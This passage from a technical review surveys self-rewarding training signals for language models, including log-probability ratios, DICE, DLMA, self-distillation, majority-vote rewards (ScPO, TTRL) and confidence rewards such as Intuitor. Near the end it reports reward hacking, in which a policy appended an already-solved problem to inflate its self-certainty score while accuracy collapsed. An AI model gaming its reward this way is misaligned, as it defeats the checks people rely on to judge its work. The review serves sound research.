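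Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without further training, to score the pairs in RM-Bench. It picked the better response 70.2% of the time, about level with the best trained reward model in the comparison (70.1%) and ahead of the best method that used a judge prompt (64.6%). It was most accurate in chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%). In mathematics and code, it scored 56.7% and 53.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through preference training, so we can't tell from this result how well a model trained only on next-token prediction would do.

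An instruction placed before the question changes the score. Li and colleagues took instructions for four domains from earlier work on domain-specific preferences, and each worked best on preferences from its own domain. On academic preferences, accuracy was 76.9% with the academic instruction and 30.4% with the entertainment instruction. A special case of the same formula is to ask the model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the answer's score. The text being scored is then the single word "Yes".

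Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, with a frozen copy of the same model supplying the reward. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They also prove that the upper bound on the policy's shortfall grows linearly with response length after this training, and quadratically before it. A better bound doesn't guarantee a better model, however, and at least some of the gain may have a simpler explanation. In the example they give, the model before this training fails to solve the problem and then produces nonsense and Python code. Rewarding probable text could suppress such rambling without making the model better at judging mathematics.

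The paper proves that this method works only once. The trained policy is already the best one for the reward computed from its own logits, so a second round would change nothing.

### Dividing by a second distribution

The usual remedy for raw probability is to compare two distributions, $A$ and $B$:

$$s(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_A(y\mid x)}{\pi_B(y\mid x)} = \log\pi_A(y\mid x) - \log\pi_B(y\mid x)$$

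Suppose the short non-answer about the sky has a log-probability of −6 under $A$ and −5 under $B$, and the full explanation has −120 and −130. Under $A$ alone, the non-answer scores 114 higher than the explanation. With the log-ratio, the non-answer scores −1 and the explanation scores +10. Features that make a response improbable under both distributions, such as its length or an unusual name, largely cancel. The score measures only how $A$ and $B$ differ, so it tracks quality only if $B$ differs from $A$ in quality and in little else.

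Wang and colleagues take $A$ to be a model fine-tuned on good writing ($\pi_s$) and $B$ to be the same model before fine-tuning ($\pi_b$). They keep the raw log-probability and add the ratio as a correction:

$$r = \log\pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

The constants $k$ and $\lambda$ are positive. The factor $(1-\pi_s)^\lambda$ brings the correction close to zero for tokens that the model was nearly certain to write. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 83.1 on LongBench-Write, a benchmark for long pieces of writing. Training it on raw log-probability raised the score to 84.5, and training it on the corrected reward instead raised it to 86.3. On the literature and arts part of another writing benchmark, the corresponding scores were 63.1, 64.6 and 67.8. Language models judged the writing, and the training also used reference texts from the dataset, so outside knowledge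 of good writing also contributed.

Training on the correction without the raw log-probability lowered the LongBench-Write score to 76.2, well below its starting value. A ratio doesn't measure how plausible a token is. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a nonsensical token from 0.0001 to 0.0002, its log-ratio is 0.69, while a sensible token that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 gets only 0.18. Reinforcement learning can push the policy toward tokens like the first one. Using a ratio to rank a handful of responses that the policy has already written is less risky, because the policy seldom writes nonsense.

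### An earlier copy of the model

DICE (self-alignment with DPO implicit rewards), the method of Chen and colleagues, uses a probability ratio to rank a handful of responses. Any model that has been through DPO already has a natural second distribution for this ratio, the reference model from that training. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the trained model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's.

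Chen and colleagues started from two such models, Zephyr-7B and a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B, whose preference training had used UltraFeedback. They then ran the usual cycle with the implicit reward as the score, generating 16 responses to each prompt in a sample of about 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The two distributions in the score always came from the last two checkpoints. These were the DPO model and its reference model in the first round, and the first-round model and the original DPO model in the second.

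The first set of pairs was clearly flawed because the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that this comes from annotators who like long answers, but they also show that the UltraFeedback pairs are nearly balanced in length. The bias may also arise because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If DPO made the tokens of a typical answer even slightly more probable, the increases would add up over a long response, and picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses would magnify the effect.

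DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for each character:

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the length in characters and $\alpha$ the size of the penalty. As an illustration with made-up numbers, take $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty of 0.002 per character and these two responses:

| | Longer response | Shorter response |
|---|---|---|
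| Log-ratio | 40 | 32 |
| Implicit reward | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Length in characters | 1,500 | 700 |
| Penalty | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Final score | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The longer response scores higher than the shorter one before the penalty and lower after it. The order flips at a penalty of 0.001 per character, where the 800 extra characters reduce the longer response's score by 0.8, which was its lead.

DICE sets $\alpha$ to the value that makes chosen and rejected responses as close as possible in average length. Trying a new value requires no training, only re-ranking responses that already have scores. The search gave a value of 0.023 per character, which changed the average length gap from 1,031 characters to −21.

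Equal average length is a convention, however. If the longer responses in a batch really are better, the rule will reject some of them unfairly. In practice it did well. These are Zephyr's results after one round on its own pairs alone, from a starting length-controlled win rate of 12.69%:

| Penalty per character | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
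| 0.023 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |

Without the length penalty, the implicit reward produced almost no gain after correcting for length. Doubling the penalty made answers very short and lost most of the original penalty's gain. Chen and colleagues also tried putting a length penalty in the training loss instead of the score, and the best result from this was 16.30%.

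### What DICE gained, and what it borrowed

Finally, DICE uses replay, mixing some of the original UltraFeedback pairs into each round so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from them. Replayed pairs made up half of the training data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama-3. Chen and colleagues describe these pairs as human preferences, but UltraFeedback's labels came from an AI annotator. DICE therefore used outside judgement twice, in the DPO training that created the implicit reward and in replay.

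The following table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. For the "written grades" rows, the same starting models graded their own responses with the additive five-point prompt from *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
| Zephyr-7B, written grades | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
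| Zephyr-7B, original pairs only | 12.69% | 13.40% | 4.58% | – |
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Llama-3-8B, written grades | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |
| Llama-3-8B, original pairs only | 18.20% | 22.29% | 22.50% | – |

DICE beat written grades by about six points in the second round with both models. Chen and colleagues suggest that grades from 0 to 5 are too coarse once most responses are good. The comparison used a fairly weak version of self-grading, because the models had no special training as judges, which had made a large difference in Yuan and colleagues' work. The self-grading method also had no replay, but that explains little of the difference, since DICE without replay still reached 18.88% for Zephyr and 26.93% for Llama-3 at its best over two rounds.

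Replay added about two points for Zephyr and less than one for Llama-3. The right amount is hard to guess in advance, since Zephyr scored lower when a quarter of the data was replayed (17.87%) than when none was. Chen and colleagues chose the share using AlpacaEval itself, which would normally be a concern, but choosing it on Arena-Hard would have led to the same shares.

DICE checked the scores directly by having GPT-4o label 500 pairs from Zephyr's first round. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model with the same starting point and training data, and 65.6% for an outside reward model trained on 555,000 pairs. This suggests that an implicit reward suits its own model's responses well. But the pairs came from the dataset that DICE had built, where each pair contains the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses by the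 length-penalised implicit reward. Pairs that the implicit reward separated clearly might have been close calls for the other two models. With only 500 pairs, the lead over the outside model could also be due to chance.

In the third round, both models lost most of what they had gained. Chen and colleagues think the cause may be using the same prompts in every round. The choice of second distribution may also have contributed. In the first round, the ratio reflects what the model learned from UltraFeedback's labels, but from the second round on, it reflects what the model learned from its own labels in the previous round, including any mistakes.

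### Scoring other languages through English

In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested that choice directly by scoring second-round responses against either the previous checkpoint or the original model from before any preference training. Using the original model gave a length-controlled win rate of 18.24%, compared with 16.74% for the previous checkpoint. Yang and colleagues argue that a moving reference lets biases, such as a preference for longer responses, reinforce themselves. This is one comparison, but it is consistent with the drop in DICE, and keeping an old checkpoint requires only storage.

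Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to spread preferences from English to other languages. They used a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO in English, and had it write ten responses to each of 3,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. They scored a Spanish answer by its implicit reward given the English prompt rather than the Spanish one, with an added instruction to answer only in Spanish. Both models in the ratio received the English prompt. They then trained on the resulting pair of answers with the Spanish prompt.

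The idea is that DPO changed the model's behaviour after English instructions, so the ratio should be most informative there. GPT-4o's labels on 100 pairs per language support this. Excluding English, the score agreed with GPT-4o on 65% of pairs when the instructions were in English and 56% when they were in the answer's own language. With English included, the averages were 66% and 59%. Translating the answers into English before scoring them did worst, at 47% excluding English and 52% including it, presumably because the translation distorted them. A dedicated reward model trained on multilingual human preferences reached 62% on the four non-English languages, which is too close to 65% to distinguish with so few pairs.

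Over two rounds, the average length-controlled win rate across the five languages rose from 12.27% to 18.24%, and English also improved, from 17.24% to 21.19%. A length penalty like DICE's was again important. Without it, the average after the first round was 14.25% instead of 16.52%. In a separate run with less widely used languages, raw win rates rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili, where better scoring can't help much because the model struggles to write a good response in any of its attempts.

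### The same model under opposite instructions

An earlier checkpoint is useful only if someone has already trained the model on preferences. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, avoid this requirement by using one model and two prompts. Their method is called DLMA, for direct large model alignment. For harmlessness, the positive prompt $p_+$ describes the coming response as law-abiding, ethical and inoffensive, and the negative prompt $p_-$ describes it as illegal, unethical and toxic. The score for a pair of responses is

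$$R(x,y_1,y_2) = \log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_1\mid p_-,x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_2\mid p_-,x)}$$

A positive $R$ means that $y_1$ is better. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the reply begins "That is". If the next word is "not" with probability 0.30 under the positive prompt and 0.10 under the negative one, its log-ratio is +1.1. If the corresponding probabilities for "good" are 0.05 and 0.25, its log-ratio is −1.6. The difference of 2.7 favours discouraging the hatred. The full score sums such differences over every token.

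Liu and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that a token improves a response exactly to the extent that the positive prompt makes it more likely, which they concede may be a little strong. Bayes' rule offers a simpler way to see why the score might work. If a response was generated from one of the two prompts, chosen at random with equal probability, the log-ratio is the log-odds that it came from the positive one. A high score therefore means that the response looks more like the model's own good behaviour than its own bad behaviour.

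This reading also predicts where the score should fail. Text from another source came from neither prompt, and it can differ from the model's own writing in all sorts of ways that have nothing to do with harm. The table gives agreement with GPT-4 on safety prompts, with simply asking the model which response is better as the comparison:

| | Pairs the model wrote | Pairs from an existing dataset |
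|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, asked in words | 55.5% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, contrasting prompts | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, asked in words | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, contrasting prompts | 81.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, asked in words | 64.9% | 64.8% |

When scoring its own responses, a 7-billion-parameter model did far better using its probabilities than a model ten times as large did by stating its judgments in words. Human labels on 1,000 of these pairs gave almost the same result (79.4% for the 7B model). The advantage disappears on other people's text. The self-written pairs were easier in one respect, because the model wrote the two responses in each pair under different prompts, so a score that only identified the prompt would often be right. Liu and colleagues partly address this with pairs that the model wrote under a single prompt, where GPT-4's preference also followed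 the score.

The size of the score was also informative. GPT-4 preferred the response from the positive prompt in only 35% of pairs scoring between 0 and 10, but in 80% of pairs scoring above 30.

For training, DLMA has the model write one response under each prompt, computes $R$ and runs a version of DPO that takes the size of $R$ into account. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original on 55% of safety prompts and the original on 8%, with the rest tied. DLMA also beat DPO on the dataset's human labels by 45% to 34%. The contrasting prompts seem to have helped mainly by producing clearly different responses, and less through the score. The full method beat a version without the score by 30% to 17%, and it beat a version that wrote both responses under the same prompt by 53% to 24%.

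### Scoring with the solution in view

An instruction to be ethical tells the model nothing new about the question. Work from 2026 gives the scoring copy of the model actual information, such as a worked solution or the error messages from a failed program. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the reason: a model with such help can sometimes judge an attempt better than it could have written one unaided. The approach is called on-policy self-distillation. The policy writes an attempt without help, and a copy with the extra material $c$ in its prompt then rescores the same text. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) gives the score of each token as

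$$A_t = \log\pi(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t}) - \log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to that token. Suppose that an attempt says 17 × 24 = 398. The policy may have given "398" a probability of 0.3, while the copy that has seen the correct answer, 408, gives it 0.01. The token's score is log(0.01/0.3), or about −3.4. The tokens before it may score close to zero. A preference pair can only label a whole response as worse, but this score points to the place where it went wrong.

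Some versions compare the two models' entire next-token distributions instead of only their probabilities for the token the policy wrote. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) does this and caps how much any single candidate token can contribute to the loss. In all of these versions, the correct solution comes from outside the model, which uses its own knowledge to work out what that solution implies for each step of a different attempt.

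The natural explanation of why the method works is that the scoring copy checks the attempt against the worked solution. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested this by giving the scoring copy a worked solution to a different problem. They stated in the prompt that the example was neither a solution nor a hint. If the explanation were right, this should have ruined the score. Instead, the irrelevant solution gave higher average accuracy than the real one in eight of nine combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. For example, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, Qwen3-8B started at 28.5% and reached 45.0% with the real solutions and 55.8% with the irrelevant ones.

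Much of the score must therefore come from another effect of the worked solution on the copy, such as making it write in a more careful or thorough style. The content still matters somewhat, because worked physics problems lowered accuracy and led to endless repetition. In another control, the scoring copy of Qwen3-4B saw only the problem, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. This result is harder to interpret, because the two models start out identical and there should have been almost nothing to learn. It suggests that the training procedure has effects of its own, apart from any information in the prompt.

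It is also unclear which extra material works best. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) compares hints at three levels of abstraction, all without explicit solution steps, and notes that earlier work also found no context that was best everywhere. The same doubt applies to DLMA's prompts, because asking for an ethical answer probably changes the answer's tone and length and how readily the model refuses, as well as how ethical the answer is, and the ratio can't separate these effects. According to Liu and colleagues' agreement figures, the mixture tracked harmlessness for Llama 2 on its own responses, but a new pair of prompts or a new model would need to be checked separately.

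## Using confidence and agreement among samples as the score

Scoring a response by confidence or agreement doesn't require a contrasting prompt or a worked solution to compare it with. This approach assumes that a model is more often right when it is sure of an answer, or when it reaches the same answer in separate attempts.

Agreement among samples is most plausible as a sign of correctness when questions have short, checkable answers. A multiplication problem, for example, has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, reason that mistakes are often random, so wrong solutions seldom end in the same answer. The argument also works for single facts, such as a person's birthplace, but it fails when the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and spreads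 the rest evenly over ten wrong answers. The correct answer will usually win a vote among its samples. But if a single wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

The assumption has little meaning for essays and advice. Two good essays are never identical, so there are no matching answers to count. Yang and colleagues note that such tasks can have several valid outcomes whose quality depends on context and preferences. A model can still be confident about each next word of an essay, but that confidence mostly measures how predictable the wording is.

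### Votes as preference pairs

Self-consistency began as a way to answer questions, in which a model writes many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO) uses the same votes to build training pairs. The model writes $k$ solutions to a problem, and each solution gets as many votes as there are solutions with its final answer:

$$n(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y_j) = \mathrm{ans}(y)\big]$$

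The method uses a solution with the most votes as the chosen response and one with the fewest as the rejected response. It drops any problem whose most common answer has too few votes.

Suppose that a model writes eight solutions to 17 × 24. Five end in 408, two in 398 and one in 418. ScPO picks one of the five at random as the chosen response and takes the 418 solution as the rejected one. The votes ignore the reasoning, so a solution that reached 408 by two mistakes that cancelled out could be the chosen one. The pair then gets a weight equal to the difference in votes divided by $k$, here (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. With $m$ for the margin, as before, the loss is

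$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w\log\sigma(m) \;-\; \frac{\alpha\, w}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

The first term is the DPO loss multiplied by the weight $w$. The second raises the probability of the chosen solution itself, which the DPO loss alone does not guarantee.

Prasad and colleagues ran two rounds of this on Llama-3-8B, with eight solutions per problem. They used the problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of harder competition problems, without their answers. Another version of Llama-3 wrote extra problems, and the vote threshold removed those on which the model's solutions did not agree. The table shows accuracy after two rounds, when the model gives a single answer:

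| Source of the training signal | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Pairs from an outside reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Imitating majority solutions, no rejected responses | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| Pairs from votes (ScPO) | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Pairs from the correct answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| Votes and correct answers together | 66.6% | 20.5% |

Scoring responses by votes worked nearly as well as scoring them against the correct answers, and better than scoring them with a reward model that had trained on problems from both datasets. Prasad and colleagues still used some labels, because they chose the vote threshold and the checkpoints by accuracy on held-out problems.

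Raising the threshold makes the pairs more reliable but leaves fewer of them. On MATH, requiring 10% of the votes gave 6,700 pairs, in which the chosen solution was correct 18 percentage points more often than the rejected one, and accuracy after one round was 15.4%. Requiring 50% gave 1,800 pairs, a gap of 57 points and an accuracy of 17.4%. Requiring 70% widened the gap to 68 points, but accuracy fell to 14.8% because the 700 remaining pairs were too few to train on well. Removing the weights lowered accuracy after the first round by 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 points on MATH.

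Training also makes the model more consistent, so there are fewer minority answers to reject. For GSM8K and MATH, Prasad and colleagues therefore drew eight more solutions at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random, and raised the threshold in the second round.

ZebraLogic is a harder test of voting. Its logic puzzles require a whole table of values, such as who lives in which house, and two solutions agree only if every cell matches. Prasad and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per puzzle and in the first round accepted answers with as few as two votes. Two wrong tables are unlikely to match by chance, which reduces the risk of using such a low threshold. Training raised the share of puzzles Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly more than the 17.2% solved by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. But the smaller model had trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions,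 and the larger model had not. Most of the gain came from easy puzzles (40.0% to 58.2%), while accuracy on hard ones rose only from 0.4% to 2.5%.

### Votes as rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses votes in reinforcement learning instead. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training uses 32 of these solutions, each with a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

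The optimiser is usually group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with the others to the same question. It turns the reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the multiplication example, the five solutions that end in 408 get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the advantages are +0.77 and −1.29. Every sampled solution affects the update, including the two that end in 398, which ScPO would not use. The method also takes a new majority vote each time a question comes up, so the label can change as the model changes.

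With this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest, so something other than difficulty limited its accuracy. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far from the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct, compared with 39.2% for the hardest problems. As with the endogenous reward, part of the gain may come from less rambling.

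Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on MATH's training problems, once scoring responses by votes and once by the correct answers, and tested it on other problems. Both versions scored 63.6% on MATH-500. On GSM8K, the version trained with votes scored 82.0% and the version trained with correct answers scored 82.6%.

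### When the majority is wrong

At the start of training on AIME, the vote picked the correct answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". Suppose three of eight solutions to 17 × 24 end in 398, one ends in the correct answer, 408, and the others end in 388, 412, 418 and 428. The vote wrongly makes 398 the label, but the last four answers are also wrong and correctly get a reward of 0. Half the rewards are therefore right, and the share rises as the wrong answers become more scattered. The untrained model's answers on AIME were widely scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of them.

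The 92% overstates how good the signal is. In the example, only the three solutions that end in 398 have a positive advantage. Training therefore makes this popular wrong answer more likely and every other answer, including the correct one, less likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can then earn rewards and gain a larger share of the vote from round to round, and it proposes verifying answers with an outside tool. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. ScPO's threshold offers some protection, since it would drop this problem for having only three votes out of eight for the top answer.

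The useful questions are therefore mainly those where the correct answer already leads but the model doesn't give it every time. On AIME, the final accuracy of 40.2% is close to the 37% of questions that the first votes got right. But the labels can improve during training. On AMC, another competition, the smaller model's single answers ended up more than 20 points more accurate than its original votes.

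Later work tries to make better use of the samples. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards everything about the distribution of answers except the winner. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives more weight to solutions that the model wrote with more confidence. *SelectTTRL* (2026) keeps the reward unchanged and selects the questions to train on. Weighting votes by confidence may make little difference. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three models on 12 benchmarks. The confidence-weighted vote was 1.3 points worse than the plain vote on one model and within 0.3 points of it on the other two.

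### Scoring a text fact by fact

A biography has no final answer to vote on, but it contains many small claims that do. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, score these claims separately:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt, such as ten short biographies of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma.
2. Have GPT-3.5, an outside model, split each response into single claims and turn each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
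3. Have the language model answer each question 20 times, and group the answers that mean the same thing. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group.
4. Average the scores of all the claims in a response.
5. Make a preference pair from every two responses with different scores, and train with DPO.

If 18 of the 20 answers are "cello", the claim scores 0.9. If the most common answer about his year of birth appears 8 times, that claim scores 0.4, and a biography with just these two claims scores their average, 0.65. An ambiguous question can make the score misleading. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also draw answers about basketball, and the model would then seem not to know his instrument.

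The score is the size of the largest group, and the paper describes no check that the original claim belongs to that group. A biography that calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist leads to the same question about his instrument, so the false claim also scores 0.9. The score therefore measures how well the model knows the subject of a claim, more than whether the claim is true. Training on it could still reduce errors by steering the model away from details it would have to guess.

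For comparison, Tian and colleagues built a second version that checks each claim against Wikipedia. They tested both on biographies and on questions about medical conditions. "Before" is the model after ordinary fine-tuning on the task:

| | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography | Correct, biographies | Correct, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B, before | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% | 63.0% |
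| Llama-1-7B, confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-1-7B, Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% | 70.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, before | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |

In biographies, using confidence as the score reduced Llama-1's share of incorrect claims from 43% to 22%, nearly as much as scoring against Wikipedia, which reduced it to 19%. But the model trained with confidence scores also made fewer correct claims, whereas the one trained with Wikipedia scores made more.

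The medical results are much weaker. Training on Llama-1's confidence scores raised Llama-1's share of correct claims by only about one point. Llama-2 improved by seven points, but every experiment used Llama-1's confidence scores, so Llama-2 was not scoring itself. The Wikipedia version had an advantage in these tests because the automatic fact-checker that supplied its training scores also evaluated the results. But human fact-checkers confirmed its gains for Llama-1, from 58% to 85% correct in biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions.

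The method of grouping answers also affected accuracy. In biographies, comparing the words of the answers led to 84.0% correct claims, compared with 79.4% when GPT-3.5 decided which answers were equivalent. Tian and colleagues suspect that word comparison errs in a consistent direction, which distorts a ranking less than GPT-3.5's erratic mistakes.

### Confidence from token probabilities

Voting takes several samples and needs answers that can match. The model's next-token probabilities give a measure of confidence for a single response. Write $p_t$ for the next-token distribution at position $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, $\mathcal{V}$ for the vocabulary and $U$ for the uniform distribution over it. Three common scores are

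$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

$$\text{negative entropy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

$$\text{sequence probability} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

Self-certainty is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the distribution moves away from uniform. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, so negative entropy is high when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. Sequence probability is the average log-probability per token from the previous section, and uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

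These scores don't always agree. Take a vocabulary of four words and two possible predictions:

| | Clear favourite | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Self-certainty | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| Negative entropy | −0.59 | −0.79 |
| Log-probability of the likeliest word | −0.16 | −0.69 |

Most people would call the model more confident when it has a clear favourite, and entropy and log-probability give the same ranking. Self-certainty, however, is higher in the case with two rivals. It gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how low the model sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, and nearly all of them are unlikely at any given point.

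Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO. The model writes seven solutions to each problem, and training makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely. After training on MATH, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500 and from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K, slightly below its scores when trained with votes or correct answers as the reward. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, Intuitor raised the model's score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct mathematical answers lowered it to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues observe that models trained with Intuitor often reason in words before writing code, which may have helped.

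The largest gain, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rise from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, is also the hardest to interpret. Before this training, the model produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat prompts, so much of the gain probably came from learning to write coherent answers.

Results also depend on which model computes the score and whether the score is used as a reward or a loss. In one experiment, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append another problem, already solved, to its answers, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. When the current policy computed the score instead, this behavior did not appear. Using self-certainty directly as a loss also ended in collapse. A reward only selects among responses that the model has written, whereas a loss changes the next-token distributions themselves. The easiest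 way to lower the self-certainty loss is to make every distribution more peaked, whatever the text.

### Confidence rewards for code

Votes are hard to use for code because two correct programs can look completely different. Confidence scores avoid this problem. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on Intuitor, tested whether these scores work as rewards for code. They used the three scores above and a fourth, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. The entropy reward came from earlier work on mathematics, including a method called RENT. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, wrote 16 responses to each of 6,753 programming problems. In a comparison run, the reward came from running the programs on test cases.

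The confidence scores improved accuracy only early in training. With the entropy reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, above the 15.4% that training with test cases reached after 100. Accuracy then levelled off or declined with every confidence score, and with self-certainty it was down to 9.3% by step 200. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 700 and 1,050 by step 100, compared with about 5,300 in the run with test cases. The models had become more confident in both correct and incorrect answers, so the scores for the two differed less and less. The main runs had no penalty for moving away from the reference model, which may have made the collapse faster.

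Jin and colleagues also tried confidence as a warm-up. A model trained on self-certainty for 50 steps and then on test cases for 40 reached 15.1%, about the same as a model trained on test cases from the start. The short warm-up therefore saved some test cases but did not lead to a better model. A model that switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0%, so the longer warm-up did harm that later training on test cases did not undo.

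### Asking more of the confidence score

Lu and colleagues saw a similar failure in mathematics. In one Intuitor run with Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on MATH validation problems fell from 73.4% to zero. One late response from an Intuitor-trained model left 142 out of its list of the divisors of 284, even though it had already calculated that 284/2 = 142. It repeatedly listed and checked the divisors with high self-certainty but didn't correct the mistake.

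They suspected that the average was hiding weak spots, since a long stretch of near-certain tokens can make up for a few doubtful steps. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback, replaces the average with a series of comparisons:

1. Leave out responses of fewer than 550 tokens. Sort the tokens of each remaining response from most to least certain, and compute the average certainty in ten windows spread over this ranking.
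2. Compare the responses to the same prompt in pairs. A response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. Give a reward of 1 to a response that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
4. Skip the prompt if all its responses get the same reward.

With eight eligible responses, a response must beat six of the other seven to earn a reward. One that confidently copies the question and then guesses the answer should win on the top windows but lose on the bottom ones.

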